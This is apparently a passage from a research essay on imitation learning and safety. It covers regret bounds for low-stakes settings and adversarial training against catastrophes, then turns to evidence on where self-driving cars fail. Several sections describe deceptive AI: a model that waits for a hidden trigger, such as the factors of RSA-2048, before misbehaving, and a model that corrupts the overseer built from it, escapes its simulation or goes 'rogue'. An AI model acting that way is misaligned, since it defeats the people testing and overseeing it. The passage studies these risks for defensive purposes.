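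Other researchers have tried to drop the realizability assumption from imitation learning itself. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) studies learners that can't match the expert everywhere, for example because the two have different actions available. Like DAgger, its methods let the learner practise recovering from its own mistakes, so they don't help with irreversible ones. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) reports that Moulin and colleagues (2025) imitated a single expert from recordings alone without assuming realizability, but leaves open how to do so when several agents interact.

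Asking the human can fail to bound errors when the learner's list of models isn't good enough. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (July 2026) considers learners that choose actions according to estimates of their value. Under a relaxed version of realizability, the only available estimate may give every action the same value, so the learner picks among the actions at random. If there were two actions and the expert took the harmful one once in 1,000 times, the imitator would take it half the time. The loss grows in proportion to the length of the task, even with infinitely many questions, because no answer can add a better estimate to the list. The theorem doesn't cover the minimum rule, but that rule could fail in a similar way. If the list contained only one model, and that model was wrong, the imitator would never ask because there would be no other model to disagree with it.

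A different approach requires only that enough of the models be safe. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025), a system draws an output from one of k models, chosen at random. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities the models assign to it, divided by the average of all k probabilities. If it accepts nothing in R attempts, it abstains. When s and R are both 1, this is the minimum rule, except that the system abstains where the imitator would ask the human.

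Suppose three of five models produce a harmful answer once in 1,000 times, and the other two always produce it. Picking a model at random gives the harmful answer about 40 per cent of the time. With s set to 3, the chance is 0.1 per cent per attempt, or at most 1 per cent in ten attempts. None of the models has to describe a human exactly.

The follow-up *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) points out that this method needs more safe models than unsafe ones, and proposes tracking failed attempts to identify and exclude the unsafe ones. A safe majority is hard to guarantee if all the models come from similar training. If four of the five always gave the harmful answer and the fifth never did, each attempt with s at 3 would have a 67 per cent chance of returning the harmful answer. Setting s to 1 would reduce that chance to zero, but any single model could then stop the system from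 answering at all.

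## The view that low-stakes and high-stakes errors need different remedies

An imitator that asks a human whenever its models disagree takes up the human's time on trivial decisions as well as serious ones. In 2021, Christiano proposed separating the two and reserving special protection for the serious ones. He called a setting low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only a system's average behaviour over a long period matters. In such a setting, developers can keep retraining the system on the situations it meets. It may do badly for a while when something new comes up, but it can do little harm before the next round of training.

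Retraining a system after it causes a catastrophe is too late. Later in 2021, Christiano told Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that a system could appear to work well and yet decide, once in a quadrillion decisions, to start killing people. A guarantee about average performance wouldn't rule this out. He grouped such failures with failures in unfamiliar situations, because both involve events too improbable to have turned up in training. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, say that developers want good average performance when no single action is catastrophic, but have to prevent the worst failures when one could be.

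### What retraining can guarantee

Suppose a system makes T decisions. Let ρ be the most harm that any one decision can do, assuming the system behaves perfectly afterwards. Let k be the delay, counted in decisions, before the system can learn from what has happened. Christiano's goal for the low-stakes setting is a total loss, compared with a system that was aligned throughout, of order

ρk√T.

The product ρk is the damage the system can do before retraining corrects it. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision shrinks the longer the system is in use.

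Consider an invented example that ignores constants, in which ρ is 1, k is 10, T is 1,000,000 and the total at stake is 10,000,000. The formula then gives a loss of about 10,000, or 0.1 per cent of the total. If one decision can destroy all 10,000,000, the formula gives 100 billion, which is 10,000 times the total at stake, so it rules out nothing. It becomes useless once a single decision can destroy 1,000 units, a ten-thousandth of the total.

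While ρ stays small, it hardly matters where the errors occur. The expected harm per decision can't exceed ρ times the error rate, even if every error occurs in the highest-stakes situations the system faces. Retraining will therefore keep the total loss low even when errors and harm are strongly associated.

### The regret argument

Christiano's argument begins by dividing the total loss among the individual decisions. Let Uₜ(y) be the expected value of the whole run if the system chooses y at decision t and then behaves as an aligned system would. Let yₜ be the system's actual choice and aₜ the aligned one. Then Uₜ₊₁(aₜ₊₁) equals Uₜ(yₜ), because both describe a run in which the system makes its own choices up to decision t and aligned choices after it. When the differences are added up, the intermediate values cancel, which leaves

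total loss = Σ [Uₜ(aₜ) − Uₜ(yₜ)].

Each term is the loss from one wrong decision followed by good behaviour, much like Foster and colleagues' measure of recoverability. No term exceeds ρ, so a system that never learned could lose up to ρT.

The theory of online learning, in which a model learns while it acts, explains how this can fall to the order of ρ√T when k is 1. It calls the total excess loss "regret". Assume that the loss is convex, meaning that it is bowl-shaped as a function of the model's parameters. Let D be the starting distance from the best parameters, G the steepest slope of the loss, and η the size of each training step. After a decision with excess loss r, a step downhill reduces the squared distance to the best parameters by at least 2ηr − η²G². That distance can't fall below zero, so the regret over T decisions is at most

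D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2.

Setting η to D/(G√T) makes this equal to DG√T. Higher-stakes decisions make the slopes steeper, which is how ρ enters. The proof works for any sequence of situations, even one chosen by an opponent, so nobody has to predict which situations the system will face.

A neural network's loss isn't convex, so the proof doesn't cover it. Christiano expected a similar result anyway. He argued that if gradient descent gets stuck, this should affect aligned and unaligned models alike, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. A commenter replied that the fair comparison is with whatever people would otherwise use, which might be a human. The argument also compares the system with an aligned model that improves over time, whereas the standard proof uses a fixed target. Christiano thought similar methods could handle this. No one can compute Uₜ exactly,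 since some consequences take years to appear, so the most he hoped to show was that the system does as well as the aligned model in expectation. He said that contrary experimental results would change his mind, but that the experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with the theory.

He preferred this way of dividing the problem because it makes an assumption about the environment rather than the algorithm. He told Filan that a researcher who assumes a model will adopt whatever objective it trains on is relying on a "magical ingredient" and will tend to shift most of the difficulty into that assumption. Assuming that nothing can quickly go badly wrong leaves less room to do this.

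In the low-stakes half, the remaining problem is telling good decisions from bad ones. Daniel Ziegler calls this the difficulty of oversight in Filan's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), and credits the division between the two halves to Christiano. For an imitator, the demonstrator can provide the corrections, as in DAgger. But one reader of Christiano's proposal noticed that this only moves the problem of unfamiliar situations from the model to whoever corrects it. The model no longer has to generalise far beyond its data, but the corrector must judge every new situation well.

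### Searching for catastrophes before they happen

Christiano described a version of the remedy for high-stakes errors in *Learning with catastrophes* (2016). He defined a catastrophe as an event so bad that people won't let it happen even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 mph in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. During training, developers can consult an "oracle", perhaps a quality analyst, who reads a record of observations and actions and decides whether it is catastrophic. The records can be invented, so this training can start before the system acts in the world. Once the system is acting, nobody has time to review its choices, whereas an imitator that can defer to a human gets help while it is deciding.

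The oracle should mark a record as catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision in response to plausible observations that it should have been able to handle. A commenter explained that if the oracle judged by outcomes alone and the environment could do anything, no agent could pass, because some environments would produce a disaster whatever the agent did.

With unlimited computing power, developers could run the agent in every possible environment, add each catastrophic record to the training data with a reward of −1, and repeat until they found no more. Christiano says it is easy to prove that this process ends if the agent learns competently. But even if an environment consisted of just 100 yes-or-no observations, there would be about 10^30 sequences, far too many to try.

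He therefore considered adversarial training, in which a second model plays the part of the environment and earns a reward for provoking a catastrophe. The two models play a fixed number of games before each real episode, starting again whenever the adversary wins. The hope is that if the adversary can't cause a catastrophe, the real world can't either. Christiano did not think this could work without other techniques. In 2018 he illustrated the problem by supposing that the Nth way for a model to fail takes 2^N seconds to find. A billion seconds of search would then reach roughly the thirtieth failure, and a thousand times as much testing in the real world would find about ten more.

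*Online Learning 2*, a later post on the same problem, gives conditions under which an agent can learn to avoid catastrophes, and describes them as very tricky to meet. The agent needs an at least partly true hypothesis about where the catastrophes lie. Training must also be separate from use, so the guarantee fails if the agent can escape its simulation. And it could be hard to know how often each kind of input will occur.

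### Failures that are malign and failures that are honest

In his 2018 post, Christiano focused on what he called malign failures, in which a model applies its intelligence to doing something actively bad. He was more hopeful about these than about failures in general. He argued that gradient descent makes a model intelligent only by improving its behaviour on the training data, so a part that never did anything during training couldn't be intelligent. A malign failure must therefore use machinery that also runs in training, where researchers might be able to inspect it. Christiano concluded that a hidden planner could be found, while Cohen and Hutter use a similar premise to argue that training would erode it.

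He also warned against relying too heavily on inspection, because developers who train away every bad tendency they can see may be left with the ones they can't. He recommended treating the discovery of a potential catastrophic failure as a near miss and seriously reworking the project. Another option was verification, which means trying to prove that no input makes the system behave badly. This requires a precise specification of bad behaviour, and he had only partial ideas for how to get one.

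Limiting the guarantee to malign failures makes it easier to achieve, but it leaves out some of the errors that matter most for an imitator. An office assistant that deletes the only copy of a hospital's records because it misread a folder name has made a mistake that isn't malign. Retraining can't restore the records, and a search for hostile intelligence inside the model would find nothing. The 2016 definition does cover this case, since the oracle evaluates the decision regardless of the reason for it.

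### Judging situations that nobody can build

Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) develops Christiano's approach for systems that might be deceptive. It aims to ensure that a model always behaves "acceptably", a standard that allows honest mistakes. The main obstacle is that some dangerous inputs are impossible to construct in training. As Hubinger told Kosoy, a deceptive model could wait to misbehave until someone had factored a famous large number. If it waited for an input containing the factors of RSA-2048, for example, an adversary couldn't test it on that input without factoring the number first.

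Christiano's solution was to let the adversary describe a situation without building it. He called such a description a pseudo-input. An example is "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer then judges whether the model would behave unacceptably in any situation that fits the description. The overseer is an amplified version of the model, such as a human who can consult the model and study its internal workings.

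Some descriptions would be unfair, such as "a situation in which this model kills everyone", because no model could pass a test on it. Hubinger dealt with this by taking into account how likely the situation is. If α is the adversary's description, the model's training penalty is

P(α occurs in use) × P(the model acts unacceptably, given α).

The overseer estimates both probabilities. If it thought the factors would appear in one in a million inputs and that the model would then misbehave half the time, the penalty would be 0.0000005. An overseer that really understood the model would give the unfair description almost no weight unless the model was likely to kill everyone.

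The scheme depends on the overseer not being fooled. The overseer is built from the model, so a model that has already become deceptive could corrupt it. Hubinger suggested using an earlier, trusted version to check each new one. A commenter worried that training on the overseer's verdict would teach the model to look acceptable. Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns, but pointed out that the overseer only has to work before the model becomes deceptive, which he thought made the problem solvable. He thought the hardest requirement was that some competitive model be transparent enough to convince the overseer that it is safe. He gave the approach little chance without good tools for looking inside models.

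He also calculated how far ordinary testing could go. Suppose a model behaves acceptably in all n training steps, and will then take m steps in use with the same unknown chance of misbehaving at each. If every value of that chance was equally plausible at the start, the probability of at least one unacceptable act in use is

m/(m + n + 1).

After a million clean steps, the risk over the next 10,000 is about 1 per cent, and over the next million it is 50 per cent. To keep the risk at 1 per cent, developers would have to test the model for about 100 times as long as they meant to use it.

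A deceptive model that couldn't tell training from use might misbehave at random, with some chance of first doing so after training was over. Hubinger found that if a model using the best such strategy got through training without misbehaving, it would misbehave in use with probability m/(m + n), almost the same figure. But he noted that the true risk could be higher if the model was more likely to misbehave on inputs it considered important and those were also the inputs where misbehaviour did the most damage. Errors would then concentrate on catastrophic actions even though the mix of situations was the same in training and in use.

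A disaster is much less likely if it requires several unacceptable acts. When the risk of at least one such act is 1 per cent, the risk of at least three is about one in a million. Hubinger argued that online learning can't by itself solve the high-stakes problem, because the system will still face decisions where a mistake is irrecoverable. Online learning may still help by increasing the number of mistakes that a disaster requires.

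### Dangerous inputs

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, later described the difficulty in the sixth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He calls an input dangerous if a system that received it could successfully go "rogue", for example by escaping human control. Developers can test behaviour only on safe inputs, where misbehaviour couldn't succeed. They have to rely on the system behaving as well on dangerous inputs, and if it doesn't, they may not get a second try.

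Carlsmith doesn't think this is hopeless in itself. He is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him given the chance, although the friend has never had the chance, and engineers landed people on the moon at the first attempt. Five problems make it harder with AI. People may be unable to tell whether a system is behaving well even on safe inputs, or unable to make it behave well. They can't produce some inputs, such as the news that someone has cured cancer. The system may be trying to mislead them, and its internal workings are hard to understand. Safe inputs also become scarcer as systems become more capable. For example, a system very good at manipulation might be dangerous in any long conversation.

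He considers deliberate deception the hardest problem, but sees advantages in studying machines. Researchers can run a huge range of tests on an AI system at computer speed and see how each change in training alters the results, which they can't do with people. He thinks they may soon be able to trust a roughly human-level system more than a person to refuse an opportunity to take over the world.

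Carlsmith's argument is about systems that might seize an opportunity, and it is weaker for accidents. Developers can give an office assistant a dummy copy of a hospital's database, with no sign in the prompt that it is a dummy, and count how often the assistant erases it. An imitator with no aims of its own has no reason to look for signs of a test. The test can still be unrepresentative if real offices contain sources of confusion that the developers didn't think of, but that is the familiar problem of missing data.

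### Where to draw the line

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) relies on this division. It outlines an argument that a system trained through debates between AI models is safe to use, but the argument holds only in low-stakes settings, where it takes many bad actions to cause an unacceptable outcome. In high-stakes settings, two of its main claims fail, namely that the stakes are low and that the error rate will stay the same throughout use. The claim about the error rate depends on continued training, without which a system that had only pretended to be aligned could begin to misbehave. As a possible remedy, the sketch suggests applying similar techniques to candidate actions before the system carries any of them out.

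Christiano himself stressed that low stakes don't guarantee safety. He imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change had to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. AI systems could still ruin that world if people couldn't understand what the pieces added up to. In his interview with Filan, he compared humanity's position to that of a very rich person whose instructions never seem to lead to anything, and who can't find out why. The regret bound doesn't exclude this outcome, because it assumes the training signal reflects the real value of each decision. If people can't see a small harm, retraining won't correct it and may reward it.

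It is also unclear who could certify in advance that a setting is low-stakes. To know ρ, someone must know the worst consequence of every output the system could produce, and catastrophic actions are often available in routine work. In the invented example, if 999,999 decisions each risk at most 1 unit but the remaining one can destroy everything, the bound is worthless, even if nobody knows which decision that is. Developers can sometimes make a setting low-stakes by keeping backups, limiting permissions or delaying irreversible steps. The debate sketch gives the example of early advanced systems doing essential safety research under careful conditions, but adds that the low-stakes claim probably won't hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems.

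Using many copies of a system causes another difficulty, because k counts decisions, not days. Suppose the developers in the example run 10,000 copies on the same retraining schedule. Both k and T become 10,000 times as large, and the average loss per decision allowed by Christiano's formula rises from 0.01 to 1, the maximum possible loss. Part of this increase comes from how the formula treats delay. For convex losses, better bounds grow with √k instead of k, and with those bounds the average wouldn't rise.

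Whichever formula is chosen, the copies may err together because they share the same parameters. A software update that changes a folder's name could lead thousands of them to delete the wrong files on the same morning. One office can restore its files from a backup in an afternoon, but the company that keeps the backups may be unable to serve 10,000 offices at once. A harm that is small for each office can then become irreversible for many of them. Hubinger's calculation fails for the same reason, since one shared flaw can cause all three of the mistakes that a disaster requires.

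Christiano told Filan he doubted that the techniques that eventually work would divide neatly into low-stakes and high-stakes sets. He used the split mainly to decide what to assume in a given research project.

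## Do rare situations produce the worst errors? Evidence from self-driving cars

If errors concentrate where data are rare, a car that learned to drive by imitation should do well on ordinary roads and fail disproportionately in rare, dangerous scenes. If an imitator's errors are mostly harmless, most of its crashes should be minor. Both predictions could hold, since a car might crash most often in unusual scenes and still do little damage there. The second prediction goes beyond Cohen and Hutter's argument, which concerns only human extinction. Driving is still a good test of both because researchers can replay a dangerous scene in simulation as often as they like, and driverless cars have covered hundreds of millions of miles on public roads.

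### What cloned drivers get wrong

In *ChauffeurNet* (2018), Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale trained a network for Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, to copy about 60 days of continuous human driving. The network received a simplified overhead picture of the road, the traffic lights and nearby vehicles, so it didn't have to learn to interpret camera images. In simulation, the network trained by imitation alone coped well with stop signs, red lights and staying in lane. But it hit a parked car in its path about half the time, and when the researchers started it off-centre on the approach to a bend, it failed to recover in all 20 tests.

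Parked cars are common in cities, so the recordings probably contained plenty of them, but they didn't show a driver about to hit one. The researchers therefore altered some of the recorded drives, shifting the car by up to half a metre and turning it by up to 60 degrees, then drawing a smooth path back. Some of the altered paths hit other vehicles or left the road, and the researchers added penalties for those outcomes to the training loss. Versions with these changes still hit the parked car about half the time. The collision rate fell to 10 per cent only when the researchers also left the human's actions out of training for a random half of the examples, which gave the penalties more influence. That version also recovered from every off-centre start.

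On 10,000 held-out examples, pure cloning predicted the human's path more accurately than the final version did. A developer who compared the two only on recordings would therefore have chosen pure cloning, even though it was more dangerous.

A misleading cue can cause this kind of reversal. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. An imitator that can see the light learns to brake when it is on. Suppose a driver brakes for three seconds while a camera takes ten pictures a second, and the light is on in every picture but the first. The imitator's rule is right in 29 of the 30 pictures, but a car that follows it never starts to brake, because nothing turns the light on. The imitator fails at the moment braking has to begin, even if the recordings include many pedestrians.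 More generally, a driver's last action is a good guide to the next one, except when something new requires a change.

De Haan and colleagues reprint results from an earlier experiment in which imitators drove in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. An imitator that could see its own recent path predicted held-out recordings better than one that couldn't, but it had about twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38). The number of collisions varied a lot between runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Bansal and colleagues knew of this danger and hid the car's past path in half of their training examples so that the network couldn't learn to stop at a stop sign only when it was already slowing down. Researchers are still working on the problem, and *GABRIL* (2025) tries to reduce it with data on where people look.

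Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, tested how well an imitator drives in traffic. They trained it on ten hours of driving by a computer-controlled expert in a simulated town. A trip counted as a success if the car reached its goal in time without a significant collision.

| Traffic | Familiar town and weather | New town and weather |
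|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 90% |
| Regular | 83% | 56% |
| Dense | 42% | 24% |

A car has more chances to crash on a trip through dense traffic, so these figures are weaker evidence than they seem that errors rise with danger. If a car mishandled 2 per cent of its encounters with other road users, it would complete 90 per cent of trips with five encounters but only 45 per cent of trips with 40, even though each encounter was equally risky.

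Codevilla and colleagues also found that the car reacted better to vehicles whose model and colour were common in the training data. In most conditions, they got their best results with ten hours of demonstrations rather than 50 or 100, because the extra hours added little variety. The extra data also made one fault more common. The car often stopped and never pulled away again, because a stationary car in the recordings usually stays stationary.

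A car that fails to pull away is a nuisance but seldom causes a disaster. Whether the imitator made this mostly harmless error or a more dangerous one depended partly on the random numbers used during training. In dense traffic, one network was more prone to hitting other vehicles, while another that differed only in those numbers tended to stop for no reason and run out of time.

### Failure rates by difficulty

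None of these experiments compared error rates in ordinary and dangerous scenes on real roads. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), most of them at Waymo, came closer in *Imitation Is Not Enough*. They cut more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco into ten-second scenes. A separate model estimated how likely an existing planner, the software that chooses a car's path, was to crash or nearly crash in each scene. They then tested several kinds of driver on the hardest 1, 10 and 50 per cent of scenes and on an ordinary sample. A driver failed a scene if it hit anything or left the road.

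They compared behaviour cloning with MGAIL, an imitation method in which the driver also practises in simulation, and with a combination of cloning and reinforcement learning. The combination penalised the driver for coming within about a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road. The table gives the percentage of scenes each driver failed.

| Driver | Training scenes | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | All |
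|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | All | 9.74 | 6.72 | 5.14 | 4.35 |
| MGAIL | All | 7.28 | 4.22 | 3.40 | 2.48 |
| Cloning with reinforcement learning | All | 3.72 | 2.88 | 2.64 | 3.35 |
| Cloning | Hardest 10% | 5.79 | 3.45 | 2.71 | 3.64 |
| Cloning with reinforcement learning | Hardest 10% | 2.59 | 2.01 | 1.76 | 2.81 |

When training used all the scenes, the cloned driver failed 2.2 times as often in the hardest 1 per cent as in the ordinary sample, and MGAIL failed 2.9 times as often. Adding reinforcement learning to cloning almost removed the difference. It reduced failures by 62 per cent in the hardest scenes but by only 23 per cent in the ordinary sample, where MGAIL did better still. (The paper's headline figure, a 38 per cent reduction in the hardest scenes, compares the combination with MGAIL when both trained on the hardest tenth. Against cloning, the reduction there is 55 per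 cent.)

The imitators' errors become more frequent as scenes get harder, but not enormously so. The hardest 1 per cent of scenes would account for only about 2 per cent of the cloned driver's failures in everyday use. For those failures to cause more than half of the total harm, each would have to be about 44 times as harmful as the average failure in other scenes. That is possible, because a scrape against a parked van and a collision with a pedestrian each count as one failure. But Lu and colleagues didn't measure harm, so their results show that errors are more frequent in harder scenes, but not whether they are more frequent when the potential harm is greater.

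They used difficulty as a stand-in for rarity, reasoning that hard scenes are generally less common. But any driver might fail more often in hard scenes, however many it had trained on, because a scene in which a competent planner nearly crashes leaves little room for error. The bottom half of the table helps to separate the effects of rarity and difficulty. When the researchers trained the cloned driver on only the hardest tenth of scenes, its failure rate in the hardest 1 per cent fell from 9.74 to 5.79 per cent. The test scenes were no easier and the training set was much smaller, so the improvement must have come from the larger share of hard scenes in the training set. The driver still failed more often in the hardest scenes than in ordinary ones, which suggests that scarcity explains much of the gap but not all of it. When the driver trained on only the hardest 1 per cent, its failure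 rate rose to 7.66 per cent in the hardest scenes and 6.85 per cent in the ordinary sample.

The simulation distorts these figures in two ways. Other vehicles replay their recorded movements and don't react, so a car that slows down more than the human did may get hit from behind. In a sample of 40 failures for each method, this kind of mismatch caused 15 of the combination's failures and six of MGAIL's, so the figures probably understate the benefit of reinforcement learning. On the other hand, a car that travels less far in ten seconds meets fewer hazards, and after training on the hardest tenth, the combination covered 88 per cent of the distance the human did, compared with 98 per cent for cloning.

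### Recent tests in dangerous scenes

Since then, many researchers have moved to "end-to-end" systems, in which a single network turns camera images into a planned path. Waymo published a test set for such systems, described in *WOD-E2E* (2025), because most existing tests consisted of ordinary driving. Its 4,021 clips, about 12 hours in total, show situations that make up less than 0.03 per cent of everyday driving.

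Several teams have since measured how much it helps to add a few dangerous examples to the training data. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) argue that end-to-end planners collide often in dangerous scenes because such scenes are rare in driving logs. They searched for situations in which a particular planner would crash, paired each with a safe way to avoid the crash, and trained the planner on just 50 of them. In NeuroNCAP, a simulated crash test, the collision rate fell from 28.0 to 12.2 per cent for one planner, SparseDrive, and from 37.5 to 19.2 per cent for another, DiffusionDrive.

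Such large gains from so few examples support the view that data were scarce. But when Seyam and colleagues trained DiffusionDrive on the scenes they had made for SparseDrive, its collision rate fell by only 6.7 points, compared with 18.3 when they used scenes made for DiffusionDrive. If the planners had been failing only because human recordings lack dangerous scenes, either set should have helped about equally. Each planner also seems to have its own weaknesses, which a tester can find only by searching for scenes that make that planner fail.

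*CriticalScenes* (2026) reports less consistent gains from a similar approach. Training on generated dangerous scenes reduced the SparseDrive planner's collision rate from 52.7 to 28.2 per cent, even though it got worse at predicting recorded paths. Another planner, UniAD, got much better at predicting those paths, but its collision rate fell only from 66.7 to 65.2 per cent. The share of relevant road users that SparseDrive detected hardly changed, so detection failures can't explain all its earlier crashes. Its collision rate before this training was almost twice as high as in the tests by Seyam and colleagues, on a benchmark of the same name, so these percentages are useful for comparing planners within one experiment but not for estimating risk on real roads.

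More imitation can help if it covers the moments when the system needs correcting. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) used recordings of human drivers taking over from the system, much as DAgger uses corrections. The original system succeeded 70.87 per cent of the time in five kinds of difficult scene. Imitating the takeovers raised this to 75.30 per cent, and a method that made fuller use of them raised it to 81.60 per cent. In one test, a pedestrian stepped into the road and the original system braked too gently to avoid a collision. *CRAFT* (2026) reports that fine-tuning with reinforcement learning helped most with pedestrians, cyclists, obstacles and turns at intersections.

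Drivers make turns all the time, so errors in turns are hard to explain by rarity. *Lao Siji* (2026) adapted openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, by training it in simulated traffic. Left turns remained the system's weakest kind of scene, and turns as a whole accounted for half of the points it lost. Nine of its ten at-fault front collisions in left turns were with crossing or oncoming traffic. A left turn requires the driver to judge what other people are about to do, and a small timing error can put the car in front of an oncoming one.

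### How to read crash severity

Simulations can show where a driver fails, but real crashes are better evidence of how much harm the failures do. To read them, it is necessary to compare reductions at different levels of severity. Suppose a fleet of driverless cars has a fraction *a* fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, and a fraction *s* fewer crashes with serious injuries. The share of its injury crashes that are serious is then

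(1 − s)/(1 − a)

times the human share. If *s* is larger than *a*, this ratio is below 1, and the fleet's errors are less concentrated on severe outcomes than people's errors are. If the two reductions are equal, the fleet crashes less often but just as badly.

Waymo's figures suggest a ratio below 1, though not conclusively. According to EVwire, the company's March 2026 update covers more than 220 million driverless miles. Waymo estimated that its cars had 707 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have, and 306 fewer crashes in which an airbag opened. Both are reductions of 82 per cent, so on this measure the more violent crashes fell no further than injury crashes in general. Waymo also estimated 45 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. If the 94 per cent reduction in EVwire's headline refers to these crashes, human drivers would have had about 48 and Waymo had about three,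 which makes the ratio one third. But with only three events, the true reduction could plausibly be between about 82 and 99 per cent, and at 82 per cent the ratio would be 1.

A peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers Waymo's first 56.7 million rider-only miles and takes its human figures from police reports and state mileage data. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, the study found 85 per cent fewer suspected serious injuries than with human drivers, 92 per cent fewer crashes with pedestrians and 96 per cent fewer crashes at intersections, where more than a quarter of fatal crashes happen. The reductions therefore included serious kinds of crash as well as minor ones.

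The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, carried out a separate study. Streetsblog USA (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent below that of human drivers in Phoenix, its best city, 71 per cent below in Los Angeles and 35 per cent below in San Francisco. Its injury crash rate was 81 per cent lower, a larger reduction than for all crashes even in Phoenix, so a smaller share of Waymo's crashes than of human drivers' crashes caused injuries.

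One reason may be that the cars brake hard even when they can't avoid a collision. In January 2026, a child ran into the road from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, and a Waymo car hit her, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 before hitting her, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (quoted in Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). The estimate for the human driver comes from Waymo's own model. If these figures are right, the impact had less than a fifth of the energy it would have had at 14 mph.

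Reporting rules can make a driverless fleet's crashes look milder, relative to human drivers' crashes, than they really are. Suppose human drivers have 100 minor crashes and ten serious ones over some distance, and the police record all the serious crashes but only half of the minor ones. Over the same distance, a driverless fleet has 20 minor crashes and two serious ones, and has to report them all. The fleet has 80 per cent fewer crashes of both kinds, but the records show only 60 per cent fewer minor crashes and 80 per cent fewer serious ones. Analysts can correct for this only by estimating how many crashes go unreported. Streetsblog USA suggests that inconsistent police reporting may also explain the low figure for San Francisco.

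The human drivers in the comparison include people who are drunk, asleep or speeding, and they cause many of the worst crashes. A machine that merely avoids those faults will have fewer severe crashes than people do, even if its own errors are dangerous. Waymo also compares its cars with people on surface streets, and a car going 65 mph on a freeway has nearly seven times the energy of one going 25 mph in town. Many of the fleet's minor crashes may also be the fault of people who ran into its cars, so they aren't the fleet's errors.

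Waymo's cars also aren't pure imitators. The company's researchers had added penalties to imitation by 2018 and reinforcement learning by 2022, and its cars rely on detailed maps and operate only in areas it has chosen. The crash figures show that a system that learned partly from people can make less severe errors than they do, but they can't show how much of that is due to imitation.

### What regulators have found

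Crash statistics also leave out dangerous actions that hurt nobody. By late January 2026, the school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses 23 times, and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine cases. In one Austin case, a student was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). Waymo said nobody had been injured, so none of these events would appear in a table of injuries.

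The error's frequency is hard to estimate. Blad reports that, according to Waymo's chief safety officer, the company's cars safely handled thousands of encounters with school buses each week. If that means at least 2,000, the cars had at least 40,000 encounters in 20 weeks, and the 32 recorded violations would be fewer than one in 1,000. But the recorded violations come from only two districts, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, thought it very likely that there had been others.

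The cause seems to have been a design decision rather than a failure to copy people. Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that a car stopped for a school bus might set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes the explanation that Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. A car could therefore move on if its software calculated that it was in the way. School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) reports that in another incident, a human error in remote assistance allowed the car to pass the bus.

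Correcting the fault took longer than Waymo expected. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the violations had happened after the company said it had updated every car, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo said it had received no citations since March.

Other recalls fit the rarity explanation better. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. Waymo then recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might slow but not stop for standing water on higher-speed roads, as Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports. In November, it issued two more recalls, one involving cars that might enter closed freeway lanes and one involving intersections where a police officer or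 other emergency worker was directing traffic. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reports that California had already barred the cars from its freeways after several drove into active construction zones. Waymo said the closed-lane incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

But a list of recalls would be full of unusual situations even if errors were no more frequent in them. A company that tests its cars for millions of miles will find and fix most faults in everyday driving before any regulator hears of them. The remaining faults are mostly ones that testing seldom encountered.

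Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" system (FSD), which steers and brakes while a human driver supervises, has made errors in common situations. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) describes an investigation of about 2.9 million vehicles that NHTSA opened in October 2025. NHTSA had 58 reports of incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. Most involved cars that ran red lights or moved into lanes of oncoming traffic. In six cases, a car entered an intersection against a red light and crashed, and four of those crashes injured someone. By December, the number of recorded violations had risen to 80, according to Electrek (2026).

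Human driving recordings contain vast numbers of people stopping at red lights, so a general shortage of red-light data can't explain these failures. Something more local may explain them, because several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland. At least some of the cars stopped completely and then drove on while the light was still red. NHTSA also said it would look at behaviour near railway crossings, but it reported no incidents there when it opened the investigation. US senators had asked for a formal investigation of FSD at crossings in a letter published by Senator Markey's office.

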